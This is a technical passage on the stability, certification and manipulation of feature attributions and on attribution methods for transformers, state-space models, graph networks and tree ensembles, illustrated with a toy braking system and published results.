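Integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit at one input and half of it at the other, although averaging gradients along a line might be expected to reduce the jump. The border passes through the baseline, so the whole line from the baseline to the input lies on one side of the border for the first input and on the other side for the second. With (2, 0) as the baseline, only the last half percent of the second line lies beyond the border, and the contributions change only from (−2.97, 1.00) to (−3.00, 1.02). Shapley values hardly change because they depend only on the outputs at four combinations of readings, and those outputs change gradually.

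### Measuring stability

To measure stability, researchers compare the explanations of an input and a slightly altered copy. For heat maps they often count how many of the k highest-ranked pixels the two maps share, or calculate a rank correlation. Another common measure, maximum sensitivity, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest result over several random changes δ1 to δM:

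MaxSens(x) = max over m of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δm)‖ / ‖δm‖

*FRInGe* (2026) defines Φ as the attribution scaled to length 1, so a method cannot score well just by producing small numbers, as it could in the DLBacktrace comparison.

For the toy gradients above, the ratio is about 32. If the two inputs are ten times closer together, at (1.001, 1.000) and (1.000, 1.001), the ratio rises to about 325, so a score means little unless the size of the input changes is also given. The measure can also miss a nearby border. *FRInGe* uses ten random changes of up to 0.02 per feature. At (1.03, 1.00), all ten changes would stay on the same side of the border about 73 percent of the time, and the gradient would then get a perfect score of 0.

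Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the network's internal representation or output. This is fairer when a tiny change in the input has a large effect inside the network, because the explanation should then change too. The toy gradient still looks unstable by these comparisons, since h2 falls only from 0.01 to 0 and f falls by only 0.01.

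### Rewriting a heat map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that someone can alter a heat map deliberately while the picture looks the same and keeps its label. Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose a goal, such as making the highest-ranked pixels less important or moving importance to a particular area.
2. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the map closer to the goal, without exceeding a maximum change per pixel.
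3. Repeat this 300 times and keep the picture that comes closest to the goal with the same predicted label.

One study tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs, changing pixel values by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck after the change, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

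Random changes also had a large effect. When Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel's value by 8 steps, up or down at random, the original and new maps shared on average less than 30 percent of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. This is more worrying for safety work than the deliberate attack, because sensor noise can alter the input even when nobody is attacking the system.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can produce almost any explanation map by changing the input slightly. They used a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated" as a target map, and the network's output stayed approximately constant.

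Both papers trace the problem to the network's curvature, the rate at which its gradient changes. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a score S = g(w·x), where g is a smooth nonlinear function. If the input changes by δ, the relative change in each feature's gradient is approximately

(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum of the features changes by w·δ = ε · Σ|wi|, where δ is the change to the input. This amount grows with the number of features, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant inside each linear region and changes only at the borders between regions.

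One remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape. In the toy system, the softplus ln(1 + e^(10z))/10 gives gradients of (2.52, 1.47) at (1.01, 1.00) and (2.47, 1.52) at (1.00, 1.01), so the jump almost disappears. But the smoothed system outputs 2.09 instead of 2.03 at the first input. If the car runs the original system, York's objection to explaining a modified copy applies. Engineers can instead deploy the smoothed network or penalise curvature during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that replacing the ReLUs can reduce performance and that explicit penalties do not scale easily.

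### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the explanation methods. A gradient measures how the network's output responds to tiny changes around one input, and it does so correctly for both the original picture and the altered one. In the toy system, the gradient with respect to x2 is 1 at (1.01, 1.00) and 2 at (1.00, 1.01). A method that reported the same gradient at both inputs would be wrong about at least one of them.

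This defence works for claims about local sensitivity. But developers usually present a heat map as the reason for a decision, and if an invisible change to the picture can produce a different heat map, the original is weak evidence of how the network will treat an almost identical picture.

The defence also fails when the network's behaviour has not changed, because the fault then clearly lies with the explanation method. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to the input data in a way that did not affect the model, and many methods still produced different maps. The recalibrated toy sensor, whose relevance under LRP-0 fell from 1 to 0, is another example.

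Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests confuse weaknesses of the method with weaknesses of the network. Two pictures can look alike to a person while the network treats them very differently. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to one picture, the network misclassified about half of the copies, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85 percent. They therefore call an input x′ similar to x only if the network's score F for the predicted class is also close:

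|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the attributions of an input x and those of similar inputs. To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks where one produces pictures and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate pair for each picture, on about 1,500 copies of it. Training takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

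Kiourti and colleagues compared a well-trained and a badly trained network on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples, ranked the explanation methods differently for the two networks. On the photographs, integrated gradients came last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset.

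The consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. OSR does not scale the attributions, so a method that produces small numbers could score well on any network. Kiourti and colleagues also loosened the definition in their experiments by setting δ to a high value, 5.0, and not enforcing a limit on the distance between pictures. The printed training formula penalises score differences below δ but not above it, although the paper reports that the generated pictures stayed within the limit.

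The definition also does not determine whether the explanation method or the network is responsible for a change in the explanation. The two toy inputs count as similar for any reasonable δ and ρ, yet the system computes a different linear function at each. A faithful explanation can therefore score badly on stability, even when the outputs are similar. In the same experiments, integrated gradients and gradient times input were among the less stable methods but the more faithful ones, while SmoothGrad was the second most stable and the least faithful. An assessor should not accept stability as a substitute for faithfulness.

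### Guarantees that rest on random sampling

Testing a few altered inputs cannot rule out a failure on another one nearby, so researchers have looked for guarantees. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" in a different sense. They keep the features that an explanation ranks highest, mask the rest, and check whether the prediction stays the same when some of the masked features are restored. In one example, a LIME explanation kept enough of a picture for the network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but restoring three masked patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

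The stability rate τr is the share of all ways to restore up to r masked features, including restoring none, that leave the prediction unchanged. For the toy system at (2, 1), masked features are set to zero. Keeping only x1 gives f = 4, and restoring x2 gives f = 5. The system brakes in both cases, so τ1 is 1. Keeping only x2 gives f = 0, and the system does not brake. Restoring x1 gives f = 5 and makes it brake, so τ1 is 1/2.

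A picture has far too many combinations to try, so Jin and colleagues test N random ones. The observed rate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = δ = 0.1, 150 samples are enough, whatever the size of the network. If the prediction stays the same in 147 of them, the observed rate is 98 percent, and we can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is at least 88 percent. A stricter standard, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, requires 38,005 samples.

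If the prediction stays the same in every sample, fewer samples are enough: N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). With ε = δ = 0.1 this is 22 samples, but the guarantee still allows up to a tenth of the combinations to change the prediction. Jin and colleagues divided each picture into 196 patches and kept the top 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to restore up to three patches. If only one of these combinations were dangerous, it would almost certainly not be in the sample. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that statistical guarantees may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

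MuS, an earlier technique, gives a deterministic guarantee, but only for a smoothed network that averages its predictions over many masked copies of the input. If each copy keeps a feature with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) restored features, which is two patches when λ = 0.25. Lowering λ further would raise this limit but make the network less accurate.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the heat map itself, one pixel at a time:

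1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the picture, and compute a heat map for each of n noisy copies.
2. In each map, mark the top K percent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if the maps show, with high statistical confidence, that it gets the same mark with a probability above τ. Otherwise abstain.

The mark of every certified pixel then stays the same for any change to the picture with a total length below

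R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Anani and colleagues used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives R = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10, with 100 copies per picture and an error probability of 0.001.

We can calculate the probability directly for the toy system. Under gradient times input, the top-ranked sensor near these inputs is the one with the higher reading. At (1.01, 1.00), with noise of σ = 0.15, x1 ranks first only 52 percent of the time, so the procedure abstains. At (2, 1), x1 ranks first more than 99.99 percent of the time, so the procedure can certify it.

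The certified radius is small for a photograph. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 allows all of them to change at once by less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The random changes of 8 steps that disrupted Ghorbani and colleagues' heat maps were about 120 times too large for this certificate. The certificate also covers the combined map from many noisy copies, not the original heat map, so a developer would have to submit the combined map as evidence.

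Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five networks. When they computed the maps at the input pixels, RISE, which covers the picture with random masks, had the most certified pixels and LRP came second. Plain gradients and integrated gradients had almost none. At the last layer of one network, plain gradients had a very high certification rate, but only because the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern for every picture. These maps located objects no better than chance.

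Unlike the proofs from verifiers, both guarantees have some chance of error. That chance is known in advance only if the developer runs the procedure once. Suppose the true stability rate of an explanation is exactly 90 percent. The 22-sample test passes it about 10 percent of the time, but a developer who tries ten seeds has a 65 percent chance of at least one pass. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but the developer could still try several seeds and fix one that passes, so the assessor should choose the seed. Sarpong and Commey consider smoothing only a partial answer and list tight bounds on attributions as an open problem.

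### How far an explanation remains valid

An explanation near a border can still be useful if it comes with a statement of its range. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, treat an explanation as a formula e that predicts the output of the model g. They look for the largest w such that

1 − |g(x′) − e(x′)| ≥ θ

for every input x′ whose features each differ from those of x by at most w. This box is the trust region.

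In the toy system, the formula 3·x1 + x2 − 2 describes both (2, 1) and (1.01, 1.00). Around (2, 1), it is exact if each reading changes by no more than 0.5, and its error is at most 0.25 (θ = 0.75) if each changes by no more than 0.625. Around (1.01, 1.00), these limits are 0.005 and 0.13. If the sensors are accurate to within 0.1, an engineer can rely on the formula being exact at the first input but not at the second.

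Dhurandhar and colleagues' method needs only the model's outputs. It tests sampled inputs in a box, enlarges the box if they all pass, and shrinks it if one fails. If the sample misses a failure, the region comes out too large. In a test with ten features and a true half-width of 0.1, three versions of the method returned half-widths of 0.085 to 0.11 with 1,000 queries, and one still returned 0.117 with 10,000. Results can also vary between runs.

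LIME was also tested on a set of loan applications. Explanations of applications inside a trust region shared 85 percent of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77 percent for random applications outside it. The difference is fairly small. A wide region also doesn't prove that an explanation is better. LIME's regions were typically wider than SHAP's, partly because SHAP fits the individual input more closely.

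A developer who has the weights of a ReLU network can calculate, without sampling, a box around an input x within which the local linear formula is exact. Each inequality a·x > c that bounds the linear region gives a value (a·x − c) / Σ|ai|, and the smallest of these values is the half-width of the box. At (2, 1), the inequality x1 − x2 > 0 gives (2 − 1) / (1 + 1) = 1/2. The result is deterministic, but the box may be tiny for an image network with many borders.

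### When the network is retrained

A software update changes the weights instead of the input, but it can have the same effect. Suppose an update changes the toy system's second unit to h2 = max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.02). No output changes by more than 0.02, but the gradient at (1.01, 1.00) goes from (3, 1) to (2, 2). At (2, 1), far from the border, it stays (3, 1). Regression tests that check only the outputs could easily miss the change in the gradient.

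Full retraining usually changes explanations more. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. They compared two networks' explanations of the same picture. The explanations should be similar when both networks classify the picture correctly and differ more when only one does. Their score, ReCo, measures how clearly a threshold on the difference between explanations separates these two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

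They compared ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Both kinds had similar accuracy on small photographs:

| Method | ReCo, ordinary network | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
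| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The improvement is large for most methods, but the Lipschitz property does not guarantee it. Dividing the toy system's output by 4 makes it 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient still jumps at the border, from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5).

Other training choices also make explanations more stable. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) retrained networks from the same starting weights on slightly noisier data. The most important features changed less when training penalised large weights more strongly or when the network had less curvature. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that averaging weights during training made gradient explanations more consistent between random seeds.

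Explanations from before an update are no longer evidence about the network in use, but they are useful for comparison. A developer can explain a fixed set of inputs before and after each update, with the same method and settings, and investigate the inputs whose explanations change. To judge whether a change is unusual, the developer needs to know how much explanations vary between ordinary training runs. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting this variation, for example as the share of networks in which each feature ranks among the top k, and treating inputs as uncertain when their explanations differ strongly between networks. If a feature was in the top five for 19 of 20 earlier networks and drops out after an update, the update has probably changed what the network relies on.

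## Extensions to transformers, trees, graphs and other models

Researchers designed most attribution methods for networks that, like the toy braking system, alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. Many other models work differently. Language models multiply quantities that both depend on the input, decision trees have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the input of a graph network includes the connections between its nodes. For such models, an unmodified method may produce contributions that no longer add up, or no contributions at all.

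### Attention and normalisation in transformers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a vector. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. From each token's vector, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens it can read, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The output for that token is the average of the values with these weights:

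A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key.

The weights in A show how much each token draws on the others, but they are limited as an explanation of the model's output. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that the weights are the same whichever output one wants to explain. The weights also leave out the feed-forward layers, where language models store much of their factual knowledge. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for transformers likewise passed relevance through the attention blocks but not through the feed-forward blocks.

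The basic relevance rule fails for attention because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the product 2 · 3 = 6, the gradient is 3 for the first factor and 2 for the second. Gradient times input therefore gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

Normalisation layers cause the opposite problem. They divide a token's vector by a measure of its size, so doubling every number in the vector leaves the result unchanged. For the vector (2, 1), dividing by the root mean square gives (1.26, 0.63). For the output 1.26, gradient times input assigns the two inputs contributions of 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations in transformers. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the divisor as constants, so relevance flows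 only through the values.

Achtibat and colleagues wanted to include the attention weights too. Their method, AttnLRP, uses these rules:

- Products: divide the relevance of each product equally between its factors. With a baseline of zero, this is also the Shapley value.
- Softmax: if si is the i-th output and Ri the relevance it has received, give the i-th score zi the relevance zi · (Ri − si · Σj Rj). The rest goes to a hidden bias, because a softmax returns equal weights, not zeros, when all its scores are zero.
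- Normalisation: treat the divisor as a constant and pass the relevance on unchanged.
- Other layers: use LRP-ε for weighted sums, and pass relevance unchanged through activation functions. In image transformers, use LRP-γ for the weighted sums to reduce noise.

To see the difference, suppose the braking system combined its readings by attention instead of ReLU units, and used each reading as both the score and the value. At (2, 1), the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 · 2 + 0.27 · 1 = 1.73:

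| Method | x1 | x2 | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.86 | 0.07 | not reported |
| CP-LRP | 1.46 | 0.27 | none |
| AttnLRP | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Change in output when one reading is masked | 0.73 | −0.27 | not applicable |

Masking x2 raises the output from 1.73 to 2, because x2 was drawing attention away from the larger reading. CP-LRP misses this effect and gives x2 a positive contribution. AttnLRP accounts for it and gives x2 a contribution close to zero, but leaves almost half of the output unassigned.

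### How well the rules work

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. A higher score is better:

| Method | Image transformer, photographs | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
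| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |

LLaMa 2-7b is a language model with 7 billion weights. AttnLRP came first in every column, but on photographs nearly all of its advantage over CP-LRP came from LRP-γ rather than the new attention rules. The new rules made a bigger difference on Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token through some of its specialised subnetworks. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, AttnLRP's top-ranked token was inside the correct answer 96 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for CP-LRP. This test measures something closer to plausibility than faithfulness, because the model may also have relied on words outside the answer.

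AttnLRP also takes much less computation than methods that remove tokens one by one. Removing each token of a 2,000-token prompt in turn takes 2,000 runs of the model. AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate values. Achtibat and colleagues did not run KernelSHAP on their language models because it would have taken too much computation.

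*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in AttnLRP's product rule. Suppose a model multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, respectively. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. AttnLRP therefore lacks implementation invariance, because the order of multiplication changes the relevances without changing the output.

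You et al. confirmed this with two attention networks that read handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights but multiplied their matrices in different orders. AttnLRP's attributions for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while those of integrated gradients matched perfectly. Neither network had a softmax, which prevents this reordering in an ordinary transformer.

They also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, by masking one token at a time and correlating the change in output with each method's attributions. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP; on longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which describes only small changes in the attention scores, whereas masking a token is a large change.

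But masking single tokens is a questionable standard. In a token-removal test on the longer reviews, the ranking from single-token masking scored 3.14, far below AttnLRP (6.36) and CP-LRP (6.75). The verdict often appears more than once in a long review, so masking one word may barely change the model's output even if the model relied on that word.

The rules may also be incomplete. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions for transformers ignored the positional encoding, the part of the input that records each token's place in the text. These versions therefore lose the relevance that belongs to word order, the only difference between "the car hit the truck" and "the truck hit the car".

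### Explaining a generated text

A language model generates text by scoring every token in its vocabulary, adding one of them to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Each new token is therefore a separate prediction with its own explanation. LRP starts from the score of that token and passes relevance back to all earlier tokens, including those the model generated.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that a prompt token can influence a later token directly or through the text in between. Suppose a model reads a passage, writes the name of a film, and then names the film's director. If 80 percent of the relevance for the director's name goes to the film's name, the explanation mostly points to the model's own words. Finding the source requires explaining the film's name too. If half of the relevance for the film's name goes to one sentence in the passage, that sentence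 indirectly receives 40 percent of the relevance for the director's name. The FlashTrace method traces relevance back in this way for a limited number of steps.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, instead explain a complete response at once:

1. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the response.
2. Replace the prompt tokens under study with the token that marks the end of a text. Add up the log-probabilities of the same response again.
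3. Divide the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens in a single backward pass.

The backward pass uses the average slope between the two runs instead of the gradient, as DeepLIFT does. For products, it uses the average of each factor over the two runs. The contributions then add up exactly to the difference, and their signs show which tokens made the response more or less likely. In the attention example above, with a reference of (0, 0), DeltaTrace gives 1.46 and 0.27, which add up to the full 1.73. DeltaTrace does not solve the problem with the order of multiplication, since with zeros as the reference it gives the same two answers for 2 · 3 · 4 as AttnLRP.

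Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using 1,243 prompts in 13 tasks. DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 tasks. On mathematics problems, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace and 0.368 for AttnLRP (lower is better). The deletion test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because it replaces removed tokens with the end-of-text token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its reference. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which tests models of up to 32 billion weights, replaces the vectors of removed tokens with zeros, so its scores are not directly comparable.

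Liang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identified the sentences needed for an answer. On tasks where the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 88 percent of the relevant tokens, AttnLRP 79 percent and FlashTrace 77 percent. This is better evidence than comparisons with human highlighting usually provide, because the model is unlikely to be able to answer these artificial questions without the planted sentences. On questions that required combining facts from real articles, AttnLRP did slightly better than DeltaTrace.

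### What token attributions leave out

A token's contribution is a single number that summarizes everything the model did with the token. Even in the toy braking system, the contribution of 0.33 that integrated gradients gives x2 does not show that x2 raises one hidden unit and lowers the other.

A model can also use the right tokens in the wrong way. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied a language model that starts with noisy text and refines it over several steps. On questions that required several facts, the model drew on the right chain of facts even when its answer was wrong. The attributions therefore ruled out reliance on the wrong facts as the cause of the error, but could not identify the actual cause.

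*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network works inside, as a separate field from input attribution. Achtibat and colleagues combined the two by using AttnLRP to find the neurons that led a small language model to complete "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This intervention is stronger evidence of the neuron's role than its relevance score alone.

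Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features that are mostly zero and easier to match with a concept. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions to such features predict what the features do. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features:

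1. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the features to predict whether a film review is positive.
2. They used SHAP and other methods to explain the probe's predictions.
3. They changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

They distinguish importance from direction. An attribution is right about importance if features with large scores have large effects, and right about direction if the sign is correct too. The table shows rank correlations over 116 features, with attributions averaged over many reviews. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests:

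| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but none of whether they made GPT-2 more positive or negative. The linear probe's weights gave some indication of direction but none of which features mattered. Explaining each review separately worked better for direction than using the averages, but the correlations among active features were still only 0.14 and 0.09.

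Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the correct explanation was known in advance. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP separated the affected features from others fairly well, with a score of 0.79 where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the score was 0.52. A developer should therefore be cautious about using such attributions to show that something missing from the input caused a decision.

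The SHAP explanations describe the probes, but the effects were measured in GPT-2. The probes were about 76 and 74 percent accurate and may use the features differently from GPT-2, so some of the mismatch may come from the probes rather than from SHAP. York's objection to explaining a simplified copy also applies to probes.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba process long texts faster than transformers because they do not compare every pair of tokens. They read a text in order and keep a summary h of what came before:

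ht = At · ht−1 + Bt · xt

yt = Ct · ht

In Mamba, A, B and C depend on the current token, which lets the model decide what to keep and what to forget. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and looked for the places where relevance failed to add up. They found three and changed each of them:

- The activation function, x · σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At x = 1 the output is 0.73, but gradient times input gives 0.93. Treating σ(x) as a constant restores 0.73.
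- The summary. MambaLRP treats A, B and C as constants, much as CP-LRP does with attention weights.
- The gate, which multiplies the layer's output by another quantity that depends on the input. This doubles the relevance, as in attention, and MambaLRP halves it.

To implement these changes, the software marks the chosen quantities as constants and then computes gradient times input with the ordinary backward pass, so an explanation takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

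Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion weights and an image classifier. On photographs, MambaLRP scored 4.72 in a test of removal order, compared with 2.55 for LRP without the changes and 1.22 for integrated gradients. The score fell to 0.14 without the change to the summary, but only to 4.02 without the change to the gate and 4.62 without the change to the activation function. One MambaLRP heat map showed that the classifier had used a Chinese watermark to recognise an object. The other methods missed the watermark or showed it only partly.

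MambaLRP treats A as a constant, so it assigns no relevance to a token whose only effect is to make the model forget what it read earlier. That effect passes entirely through A. DeltaTrace includes such effects. It computes the changes in two orders, with the original run and the reference swapped, and averages the results. Liang and colleagues used it on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a memory of this kind. DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

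### Graph networks

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer computes a new value for every node from the node's current value and those of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's value includes information from nodes two steps away.

Attributing a graph neural network's prediction to nodes does not show the path the information took. The connections between nodes are also part of the input, and the network uses them again in every layer. Schnake and colleagues therefore developed GNN-LRP, which assigns relevance to walks. A walk lists the node that the information passes through at each layer.

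Suppose three nodes form a chain A–B–C and have the values 2, 1 and 1. In each of two layers, every node adds up its own value and its neighbours' values. After the first layer the values are 3, 4 and 2, and after the second layer C has the value 4 + 2 = 6. Five walks end at C:

| Walk | Relevance |
|---|---|
| A → B → C | 2 |
| B → B → C | 1 |
| B → C → C | 1 |
| C → B → C | 1 |
| C → C → C | 1 |

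Each node has a total relevance of 2, so node attribution would rank the nodes equally. The walks also show how much each connection contributed. Four walks, with a total relevance of 5, use the connection between B and C, and cutting it reduces the output by the same amount, from 6 to 1. The two amounts match exactly because the toy network has no active nonlinearity. In a real graph network, cutting a connection can also switch units on or off, so the amounts may differ.

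GNN-LRP computes the relevance of a walk by running LRP backward and keeping, at each layer, only the relevance that passes through the chosen node. The calculation is deterministic, but the number of walks grows quickly. If every node has four neighbours and a connection to itself, 125 walks end at each node after three layers and 3,125 after five. To find the relevance of a group of atoms, the software can let relevance flow only within that group, which sums the relevance of all the walks inside it without listing them.

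Schnake and colleagues used the method on sentiment analysis, quantum chemistry and image classification. A developer judging an explanation of a new model would still need the faithfulness tests used for images, but would remove connections or nodes instead of pixels. The problem of removal creating unfamiliar inputs may be worse here, since removing an atom can leave a molecule that cannot exist.

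### Tree ensembles

Many systems that use tabular data rely on ensembles of decision trees, which add or average the outputs of hundreds of trees. A tree returns the same value for every input that reaches the same leaf, so its gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where it is undefined. Gradients and integrated gradients are therefore useless for trees, but Shapley values do not need gradients.

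Consider a tree that imitates the toy braking system. It first tests whether x1 > 1 and returns 0 if it isn't. If x1 > 1, the tree then tests whether x2 > 0.5 and returns 5 if it is and 4 if it isn't. Suppose 40 of 100 training records had x1 > 1, and 30 of those 40 had x2 > 0.5.

To compute Shapley values, we need the tree's output when some features are missing. The original version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, follows both branches at a test on a missing feature and weights them by their share of the training records. At (2, 1):

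- With both features missing, the output is 0.4 · (0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 4) = 1.9.
- With only x1 known, it is 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 4 = 4.75.
- With only x2 known, it is 0.4 · 5 = 2.
- With both known, it is 5.

Averaging over the two orders gives 2.925 for x1 and 0.175 for x2. The two values add up to 3.1, the difference between the output of 5 and the average output of 1.9.

Trying every set of features this way would take exponential time. TreeSHAP avoids this by working on one leaf at a time. Only the features that the tree tests on the way to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches it. Each of these features multiplies the leaf's value by a factor. If the feature is missing, the factor is the branch's share of the records. If it is known, the factor is 1 when the input takes that branch and 0 otherwise. Because the Shapley formula weights sets by their size, the algorithm can store one running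 total for each size instead of tracking every set separately. It updates these totals at every test on the path.

The number of steps is proportional to T · L · D² for T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of at most D. With 500 trees, 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million steps, regardless of the number of features in the data. Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so the result is exact for the whole ensemble.

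The result is exact only for this way of treating missing features, which depends on how the tree arranges its tests. Suppose another tree tests x2 first but makes the same prediction for every input. If 20 of the 60 records with low x1 have x2 > 0.5, TreeSHAP gives this tree contributions of 2.3 and 0.8. The contribution of x2 is now more than four times its previous value, although neither the data nor the predictions have changed.

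A later version of TreeSHAP replaces missing features with values from chosen background records, so its results depend only on the predictions. With (0, 0) as the background, it gives contributions of 4.5 and 0.5 for both trees. These match the Shapley values of the original braking system, because the trees return the same outputs as that system for the four combinations of readings. Documentation of a TreeSHAP explanation should therefore state the version and, for the later one, the background records.

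Trees also make it easier to prove that a set of features is sufficient. We only have to check that the fixed values rule out the path to every leaf with a different prediction. If the system brakes above a score of 3, the only leaf with a different prediction is the one with the value 0. Fixing x1 at 2 rules that leaf out but fixing x2 at 1 does not, so {x1} is sufficient and {x2} is not. The check takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and the proof covers every possible value of the free features. One check per feature, as in VeriX, then gives a minimal set, though finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for one tree.

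This check can give a shorter explanation than reading off the path. In the tree that tests x2 first, the path for (2, 1) contains x2 > 0.5 and x1 > 1, but {x1} is sufficient in this tree too. Someone reading only the path would wrongly conclude that both conditions mattered.

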